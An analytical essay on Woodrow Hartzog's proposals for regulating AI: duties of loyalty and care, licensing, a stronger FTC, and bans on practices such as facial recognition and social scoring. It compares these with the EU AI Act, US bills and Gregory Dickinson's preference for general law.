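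The comparison with doctors has also improved since 2019, at least for AI. A health chatbot gives individual advice and needs some information about the user's health to do it well, which is much closer to a doctor's work than running a social network is.

Khan later led the FTC. In an April 2022 speech, she called for substantive limits on the use of data instead of more procedures, and cited an article by Hartzog and Richards. She wanted to limit these companies' power, but disagreed with supporters of fiduciary duties about how to do it.

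### Is loyalty too vague to enforce?

Hartzog and his co-authors propose a "loyalty two-step" to clarify what counts as disloyal before a company is sued. The first step is a general ban on substantial conflicts with the best interests of people who trust the company, which would cover kinds of betrayal that lawmakers hadn't thought of. In the second, lawmakers and courts add specific rules for situations where companies are most tempted to betray that trust. In the co-authors' example of health data, the rules would be strict about marketing and more lenient about biomedical research in the public interest.

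For the first step, they recommend the wording of the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a bipartisan 2023 Senate bill that would forbid companies to process personal data or design technology "in a way that substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person". The rule would apply only to a person's experience on a company's platform and to that person's data.

The knee-support case shows why both steps are necessary. A judge might decide that the conflict is not "substantial" if the support wears out a few months early. A specific rule against health advice commissions that vary by product would settle the matter, and the company would know in advance what to do.

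The co-authors also point to the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which is just as open-ended. But the FTC has applied it to privacy policies and weak data security, which nobody had in mind when Congress wrote the law. So a vague standard can be enforceable, given an active regulator and enough cases.

But the two-step approach leaves the hardest decisions for later. If a lonely user wants to talk to a chatbot until three in the morning, it isn't obvious whether loyalty means continuing the conversation or ending it. The co-authors want to preserve people's choices and to protect people whatever they choose, and these aims conflict here. Until someone wrote a rule for companion chatbots, companies and users would have to guess what loyalty requires.

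### Licences and a new agency

The duties would apply to systems already in use, but Hartzog also discussed an ex ante rule, which a company has to meet before it releases a system. Under the kind of licensing law he described, companies would have to prove that their systems "will not harm us". Normally the public bears the risk of a new system until somebody shows that it is harmful. Licensing would instead keep untested systems off the market.

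No company could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose chatbot will never harm anyone. Regulators would need a lower standard, such as evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable, but Hartzog didn't provide one. Smith warned against making licences so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain them. Dally had a similar concern about academics and entrepreneurs.

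A licensing body would also be limited in what it could know. Ossoff asked how anyone could control a dangerous model that a person can copy onto a device and take offline. Hartzog replied that tracking the whole chain of AI would be impossible and would need surveillance on a scale never seen before. This is a good reason to license companies that sell AI to the public, but licences would do little about a person running a copied model in secret.

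Licensing was always his least firm proposal. He called it "one way" to make companies prove themselves trustworthy. The later essay repeats his praise for it, but a footnote says that the co-authors' support for testing before release isn't necessarily an endorsement of an AI licence.

They are similarly cautious about a new federal agency. They see a possible role for an expert body that helps other agencies and coordinates their work, but point out that Congress could give existing regulators more money immediately. Hartzog also wanted technical and other experts in every government office that deals with AI.

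Two of his proposals would help outsiders discover what companies are doing. He wanted Congress to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that researchers could look for abuses in AI systems. He also wanted wider exceptions to non-disclosure agreements, like those in California and Washington state, so that employees could report abuses. Regulators and courts can't enforce a duty of loyalty if nobody outside a company knows how it chooses its recommendations.

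### A stronger Federal Trade Commission

Hartzog asked for more staff and money for the FTC, and for two changes to its powers. One was a ban on "abusive" practices in addition to unfair and deceptive ones. When Klobuchar asked him about deceptive political ads, he said the law could also forbid practices that exploit people's limitations and their desire to believe things. Such a ban could cover a chatbot that makes no false statements but exploits a user's trust.

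The other, more controversial change Hartzog wanted was to remove the weighing of costs and benefits from the FTC Act's test for unfairness. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Hartzog wanted Congress to drop the weighing because it "fails to properly elevate human values and wellbeing".

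In the knee-support case, the chatbot company could argue that its commissions pay for free health advice, which is worth more to the public than longer-lasting knee supports. Without the weighing test, that argument would no longer be a defence. But a company whose product did a little harm and a great deal of good would lose the defence too, so the FTC would need another way to distinguish the two companies.

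Hartzog's other proposals also involve weighing costs against benefits. Courts often judge a design defect by comparing a product's risks with its usefulness, and the essay says that accountability rules must consider the relative costs and benefits for those who create AI systems and those affected by them. The co-authors therefore seem to object to what regulators count and who gets the benefits, and changing those things would make more sense than abolishing the test.

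Hartzog did not want to rely on the FTC alone. He considered private lawsuits necessary and wanted executives to be personally liable for harm that happened while they were in charge. His model was the FTC's action against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace with poor data security. The agency imposed continuing obligations on both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas.

### What lawmakers did with these ideas

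Lawmakers had proposed duties of loyalty before Hartzog testified. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act in 2018, and a New York privacy bill followed in 2019. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a later bipartisan federal proposal, also included a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care made more progress in the states. Connecticut's 2024 bill on high-risk AI would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An earlier draft was much broader for generative AI, covering emotional, financial, physical and reputational injury, among other harms. The narrower version failed under the threat of a veto, but Colorado's legislature passed a substantially similar bill on 8 May 2024.

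Hartzog and his co-authors welcome the Connecticut bill, but they should have criticised its presumption that a company had used reasonable care if it met the bill's other requirements, such as documentation, impact assessments and notices. People could have challenged that presumption, but a company that had done its paperwork would have started any lawsuit with an advantage. This would have rewarded the box-checking that Hartzog had complained about.

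Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs, an approach very close to Hartzog's first theory of liability. The bill Hawley and Murphy introduced a year later is narrower, since it deals with hacking by AI agents.

The White House came closest to licensing. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the title of an October 2026 article, Lawfare called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

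In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Sen. Warner's office criticised the Trump administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque. In *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, senators warned that sudden loss of access through a "black-box" process could lead customers to adopt Chinese models instead.

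These controls let officials stop a release before anyone proves harm, which is part of what Hartzog wanted from a licence. But they focus on national security and don't stop a chatbot from recommending whichever product pays the higher commission. A company also can't properly justify its system when it doesn't know what standard the government is using.

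## Which AI systems did he want banned, and can such bans work?

Duties such as loyalty and care apply to systems that companies may sell. Hartzog wanted the law to forbid some systems altogether. The written testimony of Hartzog lists six practices to prohibit. He didn't define them, but these are their usual meanings:

- Emotion recognition: software that guesses what people feel from their face, voice or body, for example in a video job interview.
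- Unconstrained facial recognition: matching faces to names without strict limits on who may do it and why.
- Predictive policing: using past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.
- Remote biometric identification in social spaces: recognising people at a distance, by the face or another bodily feature, in places where people mix.
- Social scoring: rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse because of the score.
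- Fully automated hiring and firing: letting software decide who gets or loses a job, with no person making the decision.

Hartzog endorsed a similar list from "Zero Trust AI Governance", a report that the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had published a month before the hearing. The report's list, which Hartzog quotes in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), would also ban fully automated management of workers. His testimony leaves that out and lists unconstrained facial recognition separately. "Unconstrained" implies that some facial recognition could stay legal, such as the kind that unlocks a phone, but he didn't say what the constraints would be.

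Under Hartzog's proposed limits on secondary uses and disclosures of personal data, a running app could use people's routes to show them their mileage but couldn't sell the routes to a company that trains advertising models. Companies would also have to protect the data against scraping, the automated copying of data from websites.

Hartzog intended these bans as exceptions. He accepted that AI could help scientists solve hard problems and that it sometimes works well to assume a system will exist and build guardrails around it.

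### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright-line rule, whereas a law requiring people to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The standard takes into account conditions such as an empty road or thick fog. The rule is easier to enforce, but it also prohibits some harmless driving.

Hawley and Smith faced this trade-off when they argued about Bing's chatbot, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the chatbot's minimum age from 13 to 18. Smith objected that an eighth grader would lose help with algebra, and said Microsoft could protect children through the chatbot's safety systems. He called age "a very red line", and Hawley said that was why he liked it.

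Hartzog favored bright lines because he thought companies would bend flexible procedures to suit themselves. His 2024 essay adds a better argument, describing a cycle in which a company announces a tool that people find creepy, critics complain, the company reassures them, and the public gets used to it. Video doorbells first showed the area in front of the door, and companies later added facial recognition and a range of 1.5 miles. If the law protects only what people expect to keep private, it protects less each time their expectations fall. A ban avoids this problem because its scope doesn't change with people's expectations.

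Lawmakers can later loosen a ban. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later, it let them use the technology again under new conditions.

### The inevitability narrative

In Hartzog's view, lawmakers who see AI as inevitable tend to go straight to guardrails and skip the "existential question" of whether a particular system should exist at all. He thought the word "innovation" helped companies avoid that question. They portray innovation as an almost supernatural force when they launch products, but as so fragile that the slightest rule would stifle it when someone proposes regulation.

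His evidence on whether such tools are inevitable is mixed. Google held back from adding facial recognition to its services because it feared how dangerous the tool was, so companies can decline to release something they know how to build. But Clearview AI and PimEyes released facial recognition tools anyway, which supports the case for inevitability. Hartzog concluded that voluntary restraint won't last while there is money to be made, and that lawmakers have to intervene.

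That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than his line that the toothpaste is "never out of the tube". A law can make a tool rarer and riskier to use, but people will still know how to build it.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition was Hartzog's main example of half-measures failing. By his account, lawmakers and industry first responded to it by calling for transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent. Meanwhile, companies scraped faces and other personal data from the open web, claiming it was all publicly available.

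Hawley raised a similar case with Smith. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces, without the consent of the people in it, and took three years to withdraw it. Hawley said China had used the database to train much of its facial recognition software. Smith said he wasn't familiar with that, and attributed China's lead to the mass of data it gets from its own population.

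Hartzog didn't think better engineering would solve the problem, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose police install facial recognition cameras in a station that 100,000 people pass through each day, including 10 wanted by the police. The system spots 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 100 people a day. Engineers then cut that error rate to one in 10,000, leaving about 10 false alerts a day. The police would stop far fewer people by mistake. But the system still scans everyone, and its greater accuracy makes it better able to record the movements of nearly 100,000 people the police weren't looking for.

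Hartzog told Blackburn that the law should forbid facial recognition and that there was "no world" in which it should be safe for anyone. She had asked how to prevent the surveillance of Uyghurs in China and women in Iran, but he didn't explain how an American ban would affect either country. He came closer to an answer later, when he told Blumenthal that the United States should lead by example and not try to win "the race to violate human rights". Smith took a similar position, saying that if the country had to pick a technology in which it didn't want to lead, he would put facial recognition on the list.

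In writing, Hartzog was a little less absolute. He repeated his and Selinger's view that face surveillance is too dangerous ever to deploy safely, but acknowledged "room for debate". A complete ban would rule out using station cameras to find an abducted child, the obvious case for debate, but Hartzog didn't discuss cases like that. To justify losing such uses, he needs to show that nobody could limit the cameras to them. The history of video doorbells supports that claim but doesn't prove it.

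### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Dally said that the genie was out of the bottle because developers publish their algorithms widely and release many models as open source. He told Ossoff that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. Ossoff was particularly worried about a small model that could help an unsophisticated person make a biological weapon. Hartzog conceded that tracking every model would take unprecedented surveillance. This was awkward for his own proposals, because perfectly enforcing a ban on surveillance tools would also take a great deal of surveillance.

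Hartzog's six bans may still be workable even if governments can't control who creates AI models. Dally himself concluded that governments could effectively regulate how models are used and deployed, and the bans are mostly about what employers, police forces and other organisations do with AI. Bans are easier to enforce against organisations because they sign contracts, keep records and have something to lose if they are sued. A hobbyist could still match faces at home, but that is a much smaller problem than a police force doing it across a city.

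American cities have tried restricting facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to forbid its own agencies, including the police, to use it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, had got around the rules by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, although the city's ordinance allowed only searches for specific suspects.

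A national ban would close the first loophole, since police would have no neighbouring force to ask. Closing the second would require a ban that also covers private camera owners. Portland, Oregon, partly did this in 2020 by forbidding businesses to use facial recognition in places open to the public.

### Election deepfakes

Hartzog was less sure about bans on speech. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Hartzog told Klobuchar that "bright-line rules and prohibitions" on such advertisements were critical, as long as they respected constitutional protections for free expression. But he later told Blumenthal that he was nervous about banning "all forms of speech".

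These answers are compatible if he meant that Congress could ban faked footage of a candidate but should leave other political speech alone. But he didn't say so, and Blumenthal hadn't proposed banning all forms of speech. The other witnesses were also wary. Dally thought a ban would set a dangerous precedent, and Smith preferred relabelling an altered video to taking it down.

Their caution was reasonable. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Hartzog's six prohibitions are less open to that objection because they restrict what organisations do to people, not what people say about politics.

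### The European Union's version

The European Union has come closest to adopting his list. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. The table compares Hartzog's six items with the article as originally adopted.

| Hartzog's item | What Article 5 forbids | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses; uses elsewhere, such as in shops |
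| Unconstrained facial recognition | Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Many other kinds of facial recognition, under other rules |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts about places; help for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Remote biometric identification | Live use by police in public places | Three exceptions; searches of recorded footage, under other rules |
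| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Ordinary assessments for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Fully automated hiring and firing | Nothing specific | Hiring software, under rules for high-risk systems and data protection law |

Under the exceptions, police can use live identification to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

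This is a sensible answer to the problem of the abducted child. But police can use the exception only if somebody has already installed the cameras and software, and Hartzog wanted to prevent that. The exceptions also bring standards back into what looks like a bright-line rule. A police force can argue that a search was "strictly necessary", and the operator of a scoring system can argue that its treatment of people was justified.

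Article 5 goes further than Hartzog's list in other ways. It forbids AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. It also restricts systems that use biometric data to guess people's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Collecting the money may be difficult. In September 2024, before the prohibitions applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under older privacy law for its database of faces. The authority said that fines from other European regulators didn't seem to have changed Clearview's conduct. Clearview, an American company, replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU.

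### Bans in the United States

Congress has not adopted Hartzog's list, but states and cities have banned some of the systems on it. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids government bodies to use AI for social scoring. Other American bans cover harms that weren't on his list. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes.

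In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would forbid companies to provide minors with AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or another emotional relationship. Companies would have to verify their users' ages, so the bill would turn Hawley's demand to Smith into law, at least for companions. A 13-year-old could still use an AI algebra tutor if it wasn't designed to act as a friend.

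Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The law professor Gregory Dickinson writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that small competitors have found compliance impossible or too expensive, and one of them, Bluesky, stopped operating in the state. A ban on AI companions for minors could likewise leave the market to companies that can afford age checks.

### Banning a capability

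In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that is far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill could make a model illegal even if nobody used it for harm. Hartzog's list instead forbids particular uses, so a company could keep a powerful general-purpose model as long as nobody used it to score citizens or fire workers.

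A capability ban makes sense if the danger is that people could lose control of the system, because a rule about its proper use would then come too late. But lawmakers have to define the forbidden capability. This is a version of the threshold question that Smith couldn't answer for Ossoff in 2023. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority.

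Enforcement would also differ, because inspectors would have to look inside the laboratories where companies train models instead of checking how employers and police forces use them. That is easier for the largest models, which need enormous data centres, than for the small models Ossoff asked about. Dally's warning that developers could train a model in any country is much more serious here than for a ban on facial recognition in American stations.

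### The case for older, general laws

Dickinson doubts that lawmakers should write special rules for new technologies at all. He thinks people first marvel at an invention and then fear it, and that the fear produces bad laws. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required elevator operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather enough detailed, changing information to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. Large companies also have more reason than the public to influence those rules, and agencies are slow to update them. He would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud, negligence and product liability, and let judges adapt it case by case.

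Dickinson's best example is defamation. A telephone company once faced liability because its directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Courts can ask who published an error and whether the publisher was at fault, even if no human meant to write it, and they can ask the same about a chatbot's errors. Dickinson also points to lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly. A judge let them proceed although the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify the exact software fault.

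General law works much less well against surveillance. A commuter may never find out that a station camera scanned their face, and has no injury or financial loss to show a court. Dickinson accepts that some people will have no claim because they can't prove anyone wronged them, and recommends private insurance for unexpected losses, but insurance doesn't restore anonymity.

His point about big companies is also weaker against bans than against licences, because a large company can afford more paperwork than its rivals, but a ban on emotion recognition applies to all of them equally. Dickinson's worry about ignorance is harder to dismiss. If emotion recognition turned out to help doctors, a total ban would prevent that use until lawmakers changed the law, which is presumably why the EU made a medical exception.

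The two professors agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Both would hold companies liable for defective designs under existing legal theories, and Hartzog favoured technology-neutral rules in his June 2023 comments.

### How Hartzog's position hardened

In 2023 Hartzog used his strongest language only for facial recognition and similar surveillance. A year later he used it for everything on the Zero Trust list, writing that there was "no world in which humanity will be better off" with those tools. He still hoped AI could improve health and help save the planet, but added that it "has enough boosters".

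Hartzog also argued that rules on how companies use data come too late, because collecting the data already gives them power. He cited a Consumer Reports study in which nearly 48,000 companies had supplied Facebook with data about a single user. He therefore called for "data dead ends", meaning bans on certain kinds of collection as well as use. These bans would cover biometric surveillance in schools, workplaces, housing and hiring, and advertising based on tracking people across websites and apps.

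Hartzog later criticized AI much more broadly. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), he and Jessica Silbey, a colleague at Boston University, argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as universities, the free press and the rule of law.

The AI critic Gary Marcus praised the paper in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but wanted the word "generative" added to its title, because he read it as a critique of current approaches, not of every possible kind of AI. The argument seems broader. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that it also covers predictive systems and automated decision tools, and that in most cases the damage comes from AI that is working as intended.

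In the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Hartzog and Silbey do not demand a ban on all AI, but they close by warning of what will happen "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread". If AI harms courts and universities even when it works properly, though, a ban on six bad practices won't protect them. The rules would have to keep AI out of much of their ordinary work, which is a far bigger demand than the one Hartzog made to the Senate.
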